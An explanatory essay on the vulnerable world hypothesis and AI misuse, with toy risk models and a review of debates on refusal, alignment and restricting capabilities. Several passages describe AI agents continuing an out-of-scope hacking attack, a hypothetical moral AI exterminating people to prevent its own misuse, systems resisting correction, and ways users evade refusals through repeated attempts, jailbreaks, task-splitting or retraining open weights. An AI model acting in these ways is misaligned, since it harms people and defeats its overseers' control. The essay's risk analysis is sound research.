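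Bostrom also recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, the order matters, because a vaccine is more useful if it arrives before the engineered virus than a year after it. Speeding up all technology would bring protective inventions sooner, but also dangerous ones, and a defence protects nobody until people have made and distributed it. Differential development gains time, but he does not think it can solve the problem alone if destruction stays easier than protection even when technology is fully mature.

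It also needs funding. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that safety is often close to a public good, so markets supply too little of it. Each developer gains from building a powerful system, while everyone shares the risk. He sees the same problem in d/acc, a similar programme from the software developer Vitalik Buterin, and suggests that a tax on the harms AI companies cause might help to address it.

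Bostrom thinks the value of changing people's preferences depends on the type of vulnerability. If the danger comes from a handful of states, making even a few of them more peaceful could help a great deal, but he sees little promise in this approach against the malicious minority, because some technologies would need only one willing user. Shrinking that minority enough would require "radically re-engineering human nature" worldwide. Since he also finds most specific countermeasures too limited, he turns to much stronger policing and global governance.

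He mentions moral enhancement in a footnote that cites Persson and Savulescu. A small improvement in many people's motives would not stop the worst individuals, but it might make society more cooperative and therefore more willing to support other safeguards. This hope is more modest than theirs and easier to defend.

### Why halving the minority would do so little

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would plausibly reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He explains why in words, but his reasoning is easy to write as a calculation.

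Suppose that a new technology would devastate civilisation if $K$ people used it, and that $A$ people are willing to. Devastation follows if $K$ is no larger than $A$. Nobody knows $K$ in advance, and Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. In other words, $\log_{10} K$ is spread evenly over some number of decades, $D$, where a decade is a factor of ten. Halving $A$ prevents devastation only if $K$ happens to lie between $A/2$ and $A$. On the logarithmic scale this interval is $\log_{10} 2 \approx 0.30$ wide, so the probability of devastation falls by

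$$\frac{0.30}{D}.$$

If $K$ could lie anywhere within three decades, the fall is 10 percentage points. Over six decades it is 5 points. (These are points of probability. If the risk was 50 per cent to begin with, 10 points would be a fifth of it.)

Bostrom's example fits the three-decade version. If a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he considers it about equally likely that the true figure is one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of attackers needed to kill 1.2 billion people would then be 1,200, 120, 12, two or one. He also finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, belongs to the residual and that nothing would deter them. If they all acted and succeeded, halving their number to 4,000 would still leave more than enough attackers in all five cases, so on these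 assumptions even the estimate of 5 or 10 per cent is too high.

The same arithmetic applies to any measure that reduces the number of successful attackers, so it is not an argument against improving motives in particular. Halving the number of people who can get the technology also reduces the danger by 0.30 orders of magnitude, and a measure that cut the number of successful attackers by a factor of a thousand would reduce it by three. Bostrom's pessimism about preferences adds a separate judgement that nobody can change human motives by anything like a factor of a thousand. This judgement is very plausible for people, but it does not automatically apply to AI systems.

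### A model with four factors

A simple model, devised here as an illustration and using invented round numbers, makes the comparison between remedies easier. Let $N$ be the number of people with access to a capable AI system, $p$ the share of them who would use it for mass murder, $r$ the chance that the system helps such a person, and $q$ the chance that an attack with its help succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks is

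$$L = N \times p \times r \times q.$$

If the attackers succeed or fail independently, and each has only a small chance of success, the probability that none succeeds is about $e^{-L}$. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore about $1 - e^{-L}$.

With a billion users ($N = 10^9$), one in a million of them malicious ($p = 10^{-6}$), a system that helps everybody ($r = 1$), and one success per thousand attempts ($q = 10^{-3}$), there are a thousand malicious users and one expected success. The chance of at least one success is 63 per cent.

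| Change | Expected successes, $L$ | Chance of at least one | Average chance if the starting $L$ is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 63% | 54% |
| Halve the malicious share $p$ | 0.5 | 39% | 49% |
| Cut the chance of help $r$ to one in a thousand | 0.001 | 0.1% | 6% |
| Cut access $N$ to 100,000 people | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.7% |

In the third column, halving $p$ looks much more useful than Bostrom suggests because $L = 1$ is close to the value at which halving $L$ lowers the probability most. Halving $L$ would achieve almost nothing if it started at 100, since an attack would be practically certain either way, and would only lower the risk from about 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent if it started at 0.01. To allow for this dependence on the starting value, the last column averages over values from 0.001 to 1,000, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Halving $p$ then lowers the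 risk by 5 percentage points, or about 9 per cent of its original level, which is very close to Bostrom's range. Dividing $r$ by a thousand removes most of the risk even under this much uncertainty.

Halving $N$, $r$ or $q$ would have had the same effect as halving $p$, because all four factors enter the formula in the same way. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer restricting capabilities over improving values, or the reverse. The choice depends on how much people can change each factor and whether the change lasts.

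Nobody knows how to make the malicious share of humanity a thousand times smaller. A company can reduce $N$ by that factor by selling to fewer people, and it may be able to do the same to $r$, because all copies of a model share its dispositions. Whether real refusals are that reliable is an empirical question. In this respect, a few widely used models are more like Bostrom's handful of states than his malicious minority, and he thought changing preferences could work well for the states. Protective technologies such as vaccines and software repairs reduce $q$ whichever AI system the attacker used.

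How long a safeguard lasts matters as much as how far it reduces $L$. Suppose the figures above describe a single year, and a developer keeps $L$ at 0.001 for nine years, but the safeguard fails in the tenth and $L$ returns to 1. The chance of at least one successful attack over the decade is then 64 per cent, slightly more than in one year with no safeguard. It would have been 1 per cent if the safeguard had held throughout.

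One unguarded copy of equal ability can cause such a failure. If someone publishes or steals a model and removes its tendency to refuse, and all thousand malicious users can run that copy, $L$ returns to 1, no matter how well the original company vets its customers or how reliably the original model refuses. Nielsen makes a related objection to proposals for provably safe AI, which he thinks would work only if good actors build the most powerful systems. Even leaving a dangerous ability out of a model does not help if another developer releases a model that has it.

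### Adding time

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, built an earlier model of the same kind for a more exotic purpose. He wanted to estimate how long civilisations last once they can communicate across interstellar space, which might explain why astronomers have not found any others. In his model, $E$ individuals, groups or states each control a means of ending civilisation, and each has the same yearly chance $P$ of using it. The probability that civilisation survives $y$ years is

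$$C(y) = (1-P)^{Ey}.$$

Setting this to one half gives the median survival time, which is about $0.7/(E \times P)$ years when $P$ is small. If a million people had the means and each had one chance in a billion of using it in a given year, the median would be 700 years. It would be the same if ten thousand people had the means and each had one chance in ten million, because $E \times P$ is the same. In either case, the cumulative risk would reach 1 per cent after ten years.

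To get an idea of $E$, Sotos searched the medical database PubMed for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. If everyone in the smaller group could end civilisation, and each had a yearly chance of one in ten million of doing so, his formula would give civilisation a median survival time of about 39 years. But Sotos uses this group only as a stand-in for people who might be able to exploit some future technique, and the yearly chance is an assumption.

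Sotos's treatment of nuclear weapons shows why counting the people who know how to make a weapon can mislead. Bomb designs are comparatively well known, yet he puts $E$ for nuclear weapons at only about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. $E$ includes only people who can make or obtain the weapon and deliver it on a large enough scale. A restriction can therefore work even after the knowledge has spread, if another necessary step remains difficult. Good defences also lower $E$, but Sotos warns that they have to be in place in time. Against a new pathogen, authorities might have to identify it and then develop, test, manufacture and distribute billions of doses before the outbreak became uncontrollable.

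Sotos also notes that machine intelligences able to end civilisation would count towards $E$, so a model that seems to be about terrorists also covers misaligned AI. Good values could make such a system less likely to help an attacker and less likely to attack on its own.

The formula gives every member of $E$ the same chance of acting, which Sotos points out is optimistic. If a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation this year, civilisation survives the year with a probability of 37 per cent. If instead one of them is certain to do it and the rest never would, the average chance per person is the same, but civilisation is certain to end. This second case is closer to what people mean by a malicious minority. Uncertainty about a chance that everyone shares has the opposite effect. If all million people have the same chance, which is equally likely to be zero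 or two in a million, the probability of survival rises to 57 per cent. So even if someone could measure the average chance per person, it would not be enough to calculate the risk.

### What the four factors leave out

The four-factor model assumes that each malicious user gets one try. With $r$ at one in a thousand, a user who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting help. If all the malicious users are that persistent, the overall chance of a successful attack rises from 0.1 to 47 per cent. A refusal rate of 99.9 per cent therefore gives much less protection if the developer does not notice people who keep asking.

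It also assumes that malicious users succeed or fail independently, although users of the same model face the same weaknesses. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody publishes a jailbreak that always works, and that otherwise the model always refuses. On average $r$ is 0.1. Compared with a model that independently helps one malicious user in ten, the chance of at least one successful attack falls from 9.5 to 6.3 per cent, but the chance of two or more rises from 0.5 to 2.6 per cent. The shared jailbreak would therefore be worse for a technology like easy nukes, which devastates civilisation only if many people use it.

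Restricting access changes who the users are as well as how many. The table assumes that the 100,000 remaining users are as likely to be malicious as the original billion, so the expected number of malicious users is 0.1. Good screening would lower this number. But malicious people may try especially hard to get in, and if ten of the original thousand got in, the risk would be a hundred times the figure in the table, though still only 1 per cent. Vetted users may also be specialists, whose attacks would be more likely to succeed.

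Bostrom is less pessimistic about preferences when a new technology at first needs expertise and special equipment, so that only people in certain laboratories can use it. Employers can then screen applicants, and keeping out a few dangerous ones could reduce the risk substantially during the first few years. Screening does not require improving anyone's character. American institutions already vet staff who handle dangerous pathogens, but Bostrom notes that standards differ between countries and that the rules focus on biological materials, though information and technology are increasingly the main worry. An AI system that could guide a novice through an expert's work would shorten the period in which such screening helps.

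The most serious omission is what attackers can do without AI. In the model, anyone the system refuses is harmless. Suppose each of the thousand malicious people has a one in two thousand chance of succeeding alone and a one in a thousand chance with the system's help. A system that never helped them would then reduce the expected number of successful attacks only from 1 to 0.5, and the chance of at least one from 63 to 39 per cent. Restricting access would achieve no more, because it too can remove only the risk that the system's help adds.

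### Can the minority be made smaller?

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that Bostrom gave up too quickly on reducing the malicious minority. People join and leave this group, and policy can affect the experiences that drive them to it. Ćirković suggests that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise many of them, so he proposes deradicalisation and resistance to totalitarian movements. Heavy surveillance might even cause resentment that enlarges the group it was meant to control.

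His main evidence is a novel, Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie, whom his title mentions, is an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The story makes the mechanism easy to imagine, but it cannot show how common it is. Her chief collaborator is an American billionaire radicalised by environmentalism, and a campaign against totalitarianism would not have reached him.

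Ćirković accepts that deradicalisation would not reduce the minority to zero, but defends it as a way to gain time. In Sotos's model, halving every entity's yearly chance of acting doubles the median survival time. This adds 700 years if the median was 700 years, but only eight months if it was eight months. Deradicalisation is therefore most valuable where the danger is still moderate, and it cannot save a world in which a great many people already have the means to act.

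He also thinks that even a Type-1 attack probably requires some minimum number of people to cooperate, which would help his case considerably. Suppose an attack needs five associates, each of whom decides independently whether to take part. Halving each person's chance of being willing then makes it 32 times less likely that all five are. The true benefit would be smaller, because extremists look for one another and real conspirators are therefore not a random sample. The protection would also weaken if AI systems could replace some of the accomplices.

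### Objections to the hypothesis

Ćirković also objects that inventors don't draw from the urn at random, because technologies build on one another in ways that experts can partly foresee. He wants researchers to map this structure and identify dangerous technologies before anyone develops them. He compares the task to car repair, which looks hopeless to someone who sees only thousands of parts but is routine for a mechanic who knows how they fit together. The comparison is rather optimistic, since mechanics work on machines that already exist. A good map would also help attackers, and Bostrom warns that assessing risks can itself create dangerous information. Still, developers who test a new AI model for dangerous abilities before release are doing something like this on a small scale, and it seems better than waiting to see whether a technology turns out to be dangerous.

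Nielsen's more basic doubt is that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that people might ever develop. Even if someone invented a cheap device that killed everyone, that would not show that such an invention had been nearly inevitable. He contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such dangers are extremely unlikely to arise even without much stronger government, and treats the two as ends of a continuum. He thinks most people who work on advanced technology assume the friendly end without arguing for it.

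A long record without disaster does little to show that no hidden danger exists. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Ordinary fires would never start there, so the inhabitants might know nothing of fire. But once they understood enough chemistry, one of them might make some oxygen and a strong spark, and set the sands alight across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how a danger could stay hidden until people learned enough to cause it.

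He also points out that no technology is dangerous in isolation. Fire does much less damage in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade, and a pathogen that could cause a pandemic in one population may not do so in another that is already immune. Bostrom allows for this by counting a technology as a Type-1 vulnerability only if it makes devastation extremely likely in the world as it is by default. His definition therefore includes the failure of ordinary defences, so whether any particular biological technique or AI system meets it has to be established separately.

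Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That position is fair but gives little guidance on how much to sacrifice for safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends treating imagined catastrophes as explorations with explicit assumptions, and finding separate evidence for each step: what starts the failure, how it spreads, what could contain it, and what would make recovery impossible. The four-factor model covers only the first step. Its parameters $N$, $p$, $r$ and $q$ don't determine whether a "success" kills a thousand people or a billion.

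## Philosophical argument: does aligned AI reduce misuse or enable it?

Training an AI system to refuse harmful requests should make a malicious minority less dangerous. But much alignment research aims to make systems do what people want, and some people want to cause harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) presents this as a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that can do every kind of intellectual work much better than humans. A misaligned AGI may take control of the world away from people, but if an AGI does what its operators want, they may use it to take control themselves or to cause some other catastrophe.

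### A trade-off that depends on the technique

The fear of an AI takeover rests mainly on the idea that a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire power and resources, because they would help it achieve that goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this argument credible but not established. One objection is that an AGI might be a collection of habits from training, with no overall goal to maximise. They reply that those habits could include seeking power, as they may in humans. But they accept that such a system might be less inclined to extreme measures, as might one whose goals are limited in time and scope.

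The philosopher Simon Friederich has argued that a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want, so malicious operators will get malicious results. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that the risk of misuse depends on whose goals the system shares. Members of a group can use a system that serves only that group against everyone else, but a system that gives proper weight to every being whose interests count morally would not disregard anyone's interests.

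Alignment also comes in degrees, and it can be static or dynamic. A statically aligned system shares its operators' goals as they are now, while a dynamically aligned one adapts as those goals change. Someone trying to establish a dictatorship would probably need the dynamic kind, because the plan would have many steps and change along the way. In principle, a system could therefore be aligned enough not to seize power without being obedient enough to help anyone else seize it. Partial alignment could also have a worse result, doing little to prevent an AI takeover while still letting somebody carry out a single catastrophic attack.

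For these reasons, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat the conflict as a trade-off whose size researchers must determine for each technique. They expect the trade-off to be real for several current techniques, because a completely unaligned system would be too unreliable for anyone to use in carrying out a complicated plan.

Their main example is training from feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers like the ones those people prefer. In constitutional AI, another model makes the comparisons, guided by written principles. Developers usually use both methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model as useful to a poisoner as to a pharmacist, and only harmlessness makes it less useful to the poisoner. A model with no training in helpfulness might therefore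 be less dangerous than one trained in all three, even though it had never learned to refuse. Constitutional AI's inventors acknowledged that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity directly, can make a model more honest or less so. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, a survey of alignment's limits, Großmann (2026) describes a related worry that the more sharply a model separates good behaviour from bad, the easier it may be for an adversary to swap the two. Corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct its goals, has a similar drawback, since whoever can correct bad goals can also replace good ones.

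These techniques require different levels of access. Anyone who can chat with a model can try to jailbreak it, but retraining it requires at least a service that lets customers adjust the model, and representation engineering requires access to its internal workings. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are therefore as worried about designers as about users. A dictator could force a company's engineers to retrain a safe model, which vetting customers would not prevent.

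This shows that alignment techniques can help attackers, but not how much. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not recommend giving up these techniques, since the techniques may prevent more harm than they enable. They favour more work on robustness, or keeping a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it. They also favour measures that reduce both misalignment and misuse, such as compulsory risk assessments, clearer liability and less racing between developers.

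### Is easier alignment bad on balance?

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, criticises a proposal by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini to build advanced AI out of "language agents", which store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences and use a language model to act on them. A developer could then state a goal in words instead of translating it into a mathematical reward, and could read the agent's plans. Yum accepts that this would make alignment easier, but worries that it would also make it easier to give AI systems destructive goals. He expects more people to build destructive systems as a result, and thinks the harm will probably outweigh the good. Readable plans could also help an attacker. An organisation afraid to let an AI design a biological weapon, in case it made a mistake, might go ahead if it could check the AI's reasoning.

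A general method for instilling goals almost certainly works for bad goals too. The claim about the overall balance needs more support, and Yum gives three reasons for it. First, some harms are irreversible, whereas no benefit can guarantee that humanity survives forever. Second, criminals can deploy a system at once, while a hospital has to wait for tests and approval. Third, he says it is "generally much easier to cause harm than to sustain beneficial impacts", which is very close to Persson and Savulescu's premise.

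Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, objects that Yum makes the wrong comparison. To judge an alignment strategy, one should compare a world that adopts it with a world in which AI research continues at its normal pace without it. Yum weighs benefits such as better cancer detection against harms such as surveillance and cyberattacks, but most of these depend on advances that would come with or without alignment, so they would occur in both worlds. Yum also leaves out the harm that alignment is supposed to prevent, a catastrophe caused by a misaligned system.

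Yum says that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, and mentions a program that was meant to write Christmas carols but produced nonsense. Kirk-Giannini answers that people who fear misalignment are thinking of systems that competently pursue unintended goals. Großmann cites a better and more recent example than the carols, from an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The AI agents recognised that the attack was outside their intended task and carried on. One agent wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

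A simple calculation shows what Yum would have to establish. Let $a$ be the chance that people can control a given advanced AI system. Let $t$ be the chance that the system causes a catastrophe if they cannot, and $u$ the chance that somebody uses it to cause one if they can. The overall risk is

$$(1-a)\,t + a\,u,$$

so better control lowers the risk whenever $u$ is smaller than $t$, and raises it whenever $u$ is larger. With $t$ at 20 per cent and $u$ at 10 per cent, raising $a$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the risk from 15 to 11 per cent. If $u$ is 30 per cent, the same improvement raises the risk from 25 to 29 per cent. (These are invented figures, and they treat all catastrophes as equally bad. A takeover that ended humanity would be Ultimate Harm, while most attacks would fall far short of it.)

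Yum gives no reason to think that $u$ is larger than $t$. The harm–benefit asymmetry is not a reason either, because if destruction is easy, it is easy for a misaligned AI as well as for a terrorist, which raises both $u$ and $t$. Preventing extinction does as much good as causing it does harm, so his point about irreversible harms fails, as does Persson and Savulescu's reply about the doomsday machine.

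Yum's practical advice is milder than his argument. He thinks it would be too rash to avoid language agents altogether, and recommends separate tools against dangerous people and against dangerous systems. Kirk-Giannini, who agrees that malicious use is a serious risk, could accept most of this advice.

### Power and the pace of progress

Kirk-Giannini's comparison assumes that alignment work doesn't change the pace of AI research. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that it speeds research up. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano began developing in the mid-2010s with safety in mind. RLHF later made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product, and ChatGPT's success helped to start an expensive race towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that outperforms humans at almost everything. If Nielsen is right, alignment research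 also brings more powerful systems sooner, before institutions and defences are ready for them. The calculation above omits this drawback because it takes the AI system as given.

The harm RLHF did by contributing to the race is hard to estimate. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make chatbots pleasant to use, and somebody else would probably have found a similar method before long. That makes RLHF's contribution smaller, but doesn't eliminate it.

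Nielsen's more basic claim is that ASI is dangerous because of the power it confers, whoever controls it. The vulnerable world hypothesis implies that there may be a cheap way to kill most of humanity, which Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin". If one exists, an ASI that understands biology well enough to cure diseases may also be able to find it, and it then matters little whether a rogue system or a doomsday cult uses it. Nielsen rejects the idea of making humans more intelligent to keep up, because that would also give people more power without making that power safer. Persson and Savulescu made the same objection to cognitive enhancement in 2008.

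He expects guardrails to be unstable. Understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear goal, he argues, but a guardrail requires people to agree on which truths are too dangerous to reveal. Armed forces, open-source developers and people who value knowledge for its own sake will disagree about this, and some will restrict almost nothing. They can also reuse the techniques that safety researchers developed. He therefore considers it "intrinsically far easier" to build an unrestricted system than an aligned one.

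If unrestricted systems are easier to build, it is hard to see why alignment research would speed up AI development, as it does in the RLHF example. The explanation lies in Nielsen's use of "alignment" for two things. User alignment makes a system useful enough to sell, which attracts money. Moral alignment adds refusals, which a less scrupulous developer can leave out. Someone who wants to cause harm would want a system with user alignment but no moral alignment. Nielsen's argument is therefore a good reason not to mistake user alignment for safety, but a much weaker reason to oppose research into moral alignment.

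Leaving out the guardrails makes a leading AI system easier to build but saves only part of its cost, and very few members of a malicious minority could pay the rest. The others depend on a company or a state to sell, publish or lose a system that will help them. Nielsen allows for this when he predicts a great jump in what individuals can do "unless individuals are denied access to the fruits of these systems". But he does little to develop that exception, which is a case for restricting access. He would rather strengthen governance and defensive technology outside the AI companies, and he suggests that safety researchers ask whether their work makes those companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere.

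Some readers took him to mean that nobody should align ASI. He replied with the example of a swimmer who has weak arms and wants to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms would help, but training only the arms would eventually make the swimmer slower. Likewise, control over ASI may be useful but still leave humanity in danger. This position is sensible and less drastic than his statement that it doesn't matter whether humans control the systems. Control matters if the people in charge would use the same knowledge of biology to make vaccines.

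### Systems that refuse

Moral alignment requires an AI to refuse some operators' requests. The forum essay *Intent alignment without moral alignment probably leads to catastrophe* gives the example of an operator who wants to hurt animals for fun. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers aligning AI with principles instead of users' wishes, and mentions John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people do as they like unless they harm someone else. Such principles can protect third parties, including people not yet born.

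One difficulty with shaping AI values is that people disagree about morality. The essay concludes that nobody should build powerful AI until philosophers have made much more progress. That may be right for an AI meant to run the world, but a system does not need a complete moral theory to refuse to help with a massacre. Almost every moral outlook condemns mass murder, which is the case that matters most when the threat is a malicious minority. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly proposes built-in guardrails against obvious wrongs such as blackmail, while treating moral values in general as complex, dependent on context and hard to instil.

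Ignorance is a more serious obstacle than disagreement, because an AI system with excellent values may not know who is asking or why. Großmann reports a game theory result by Mattsson and colleagues that if an AI cannot tell well-meaning users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the former also helps the latter. In his example, a small group of hackers comes across a target that runs on unfamiliar software. An AI explains how the software is organised, interprets some logs and adapts existing code. Each answer is acceptable, but together they may make possible an attack that the group would otherwise have abandoned. The group could deceive a human expert of perfect character just as easily. Better values would not solve this problem, but giving the AI more information about its users might, as might building it without the ability that malicious users need.

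Refusal also shifts power from users to developers, because developers who can make a model override some of its users gain a kind of control that those users lose. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three things that researchers call alignment: doing tasks reliably, avoiding harm to society (which includes malicious use), and not taking over. Progress on one can set back another. For example, a model that knows more about the world can more easily resist a user's false beliefs but may also be better at deceiving the people who oversee it.

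Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider a stronger form of refusal, in which an AGI has the lasting goal of preventing its own misuse. Since it would be more capable than any attacker, it would probably succeed most of the time. They doubt that developers will build such a system, because customers want assistants that do what they ask and many safety researchers want systems that people can correct. A system that kept its goals when a terrorist tried to retrain it might also resist its developers when they tried to correct a mistake in those goals.

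### When a moral AI is unsafe

D'Alessandro shows how such a mistake could be dangerous even if the goals came from a respectable moral theory. He concentrates on deontology, a family of theories based on duties and prohibitions, which seems safe because it forbids many kinds of harm. Moderate versions hold that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. D'Alessandro also calls this a harm–benefit asymmetry, but it is about how much harms and benefits matter morally, whereas Persson and Savulescu's claim is about how easy they are to bring about.

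Having a child brings about all the pain and pleasure in that child's life. If causing pain is permissible only when the benefits are dramatically greater, as the principle holds, and in an ordinary life they are not, then having children is wrong. An AI that accepted this might merely refuse to help with fertility treatment. But it might also expect people to use it, or a later version, to colonise the galaxy and so bring $10^{23}$ or more new beings into existence. Some deontologists think an agent should commit a smaller wrong now to stop itself from committing much greater ones later. An AI that agreed could decide to disable or exterminate the roughly $10^{10}$ people alive today before they could make it help.

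Hardly anyone who holds the theory would act like this. D'Alessandro points out that most people would take such a conclusion as evidence against the theory, and argues that we cannot rely on an AI to do the same. His example is less convincing for models that learn from huge numbers of human judgements, which include a good deal of common sense, than for a machine that deduces everything from one principle. But developers cannot test a model in the situation he describes, and its common sense might fail there.

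The AI in the example goes much further than refusing harmful requests, because it acts against people to prevent its own future misuse. A system that only refused such requests would be useless to most of the malicious minority and would have no mandate to interfere with anyone. But it would not defend itself against retraining, so someone else would have to protect it.

Adding an absolute ban on killing does not easily solve the problem. Almost every act has some tiny chance of causing a death, so a strict ban would leave the AI unable to do anything. A ban on acts above a certain level of risk would let it act, but would give it no way to choose when every option exceeded that level, even between one that would kill a thousand people and one that would kill everyone. D'Alessandro still sees value in moral alignment, but he recommends putting safety first when the possible harm is catastrophic,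 partly because people can usually reverse a safety measure but cannot reverse extinction.

### Aligned systems together

Großmann argues that society might not be safe even if every AI system were aligned, because alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems need not behave well as a group. He cites a study by Shen and colleagues of models trained to follow the written constitution of Anthropic's model Claude. Teams of these models achieved business goals more effectively than single models, but the teams' solutions followed ethical principles less well. Großmann concedes that neither this study nor the others he cites established that the individual models were perfectly aligned. The studies therefore support only the weaker claim that safety training can fail to carry over to a team.

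His example of official paperwork applies even if the models have no flaws. People could always send an authority hundreds of objections or applications, but most didn't because it took too much work. If honest AI assistants do that work for everyone, they could overwhelm the authority even though none of them does anything wrong.

A malicious user can exploit the same gap to get around refusals by dividing a project into harmless-looking pieces and giving each one to a different system, so that no single request appears to warrant refusal. Removing a dangerous ability works better against this tactic. If no available system can supply an essential step, combining their answers will not supply it either, unless the systems work it out together or the user finds it elsewhere. Großmann's own conclusion is broader. He still values alignment as one form of risk control, but wants societies to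 monitor the effects of AI continuously and become more resilient, without waiting for a solution to alignment that may never come.

### Shaping models and improving people

The case for shaping AI values looks better when the alternative is the remedy Persson and Savulescu proposed. Gibson (2020) recounts in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* that they suggested in 2008 that moral enhancement would have to be compulsory to prevent Ultimate Harm, because the people who needed it most would be the least likely to volunteer. AI developers do not have this problem, because a few of them train the models that a billion people use, including people who would never have agreed to be morally enhanced themselves.

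Methods for shaping AI values are also further along than methods for morally enhancing people. According to *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, hopes for the latter are extrapolated from a few studies of drugs such as oxytocin and propranolol. *Better living through chemistry* adds that a drug that changes feelings may not improve conduct. Ecstasy encourages compassion, for example, but someone under its influence may behave worse when morality requires following an abstract principle or helping strangers far away. Developers can at least test a model in thousands of such situations and retrain it if it does badly.

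One old objection applies to both remedies. Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, doubts that people too morally deficient to solve the world's problems can be trusted to design and run their own improvement. With AI, far fewer people have to be trustworthy, but each of them matters much more, and so do their mistakes. A developer's error goes into every copy of the model, while a teacher who gives one child bad values does limited damage.

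Value-shaping has a narrower effect than moral enhancement would. Someone who lost the wish to kill would not use a car, a gun, an AI system or anything else to do it. A model's refusal to help leaves the person asking unchanged and free to try another model or do without one. So Persson and Savulescu's remedy would have to reach almost every dangerous person, while value-shaping has to reach every model capable enough to make a dangerous difference. There are far fewer such models than people, which makes the task look manageable.

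But models are easier to corrupt than people, because anyone who holds a model's weights (its parameters) can retrain it. Nielsen cites an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt in which it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an open-weight model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. The moral enhancement of people that Persson and Savulescu discuss doesn't carry the same risk, because a thief can't copy an enhanced person and train the copies to kill.

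## Arguments about what each remedy costs

A thief who steals a model that lacks a dangerous ability has to train that ability into it before he can use it to do harm. This is an advantage of restriction over refusal training, but restriction also denies the ability to well-meaning users.

### The benefits lost to restriction

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Almost anything that prevents bad uses of AI also gets in the way of good ones, and they suggest judging a measure by two ratios:

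$$\text{Value Ratio} = \frac{\text{number of misuses}}{\text{number of uses}} \times \frac{\text{average harm of a misuse}}{\text{average value of a use}}$$

$$\text{Targetedness Ratio} = \frac{\text{share of misuses affected}}{\text{share of uses affected}} \times \frac{\text{average effect on those misuses}}{\text{average effect on those uses}}$$

The product of the ratios is the harm the measure prevents divided by the benefit it destroys. A product above 1 favours the measure, before counting its expense and any loss of privacy.

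Suppose that one request in a million is malicious, and that a filter blocks 99 per cent of malicious requests and 1 per cent of the rest. The filter is worthwhile if a malicious request does more than about 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one does good. Help with mass murder would easily exceed that threshold, but help with a petty fraud probably would not. If nine out of ten blocked attackers got the same help elsewhere, the threshold would rise to about 100,000. Persson and Savulescu's premise affects only how the harm of an average misuse compares with the good of an average use. Even if the premise is true, a restriction can do more harm than good, because good uses are so much more common.

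Removing an ability affects all its uses and misuses alike. If removal eliminates both completely, the Targetedness Ratio is 1, and removal makes sense only if the ability does more harm than good overall. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of DeepNude, an application that removed people's clothing in photographs. Filters and vetting can in principle do better by distinguishing good uses from bad, but they often do so poorly. For example, a filter on an image generator might reject a request that mentions the breast stroke and accept one for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid.

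Refusal training, too, blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. A model that refuses to explain how to hack a network also refuses the people who protect it. Anderljung and Hazell classify refusal training as a way of modifying capabilities. So this trade-off is not in itself a reason to prefer shaping values to restricting capabilities.

All these measures come at the start of what Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse Chain, in which someone acquires the capabilities for a misuse, the misuse causes harm, and people respond. Spam filters work in the middle of the chain and criminal penalties at the end. Later measures are usually better targeted, because by then people know more about what the user has done. Anderljung and Hazell therefore think that restricting capabilities is warranted when later measures are insufficient, the potential harm is large, and the restrictions would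 mostly spare good uses.

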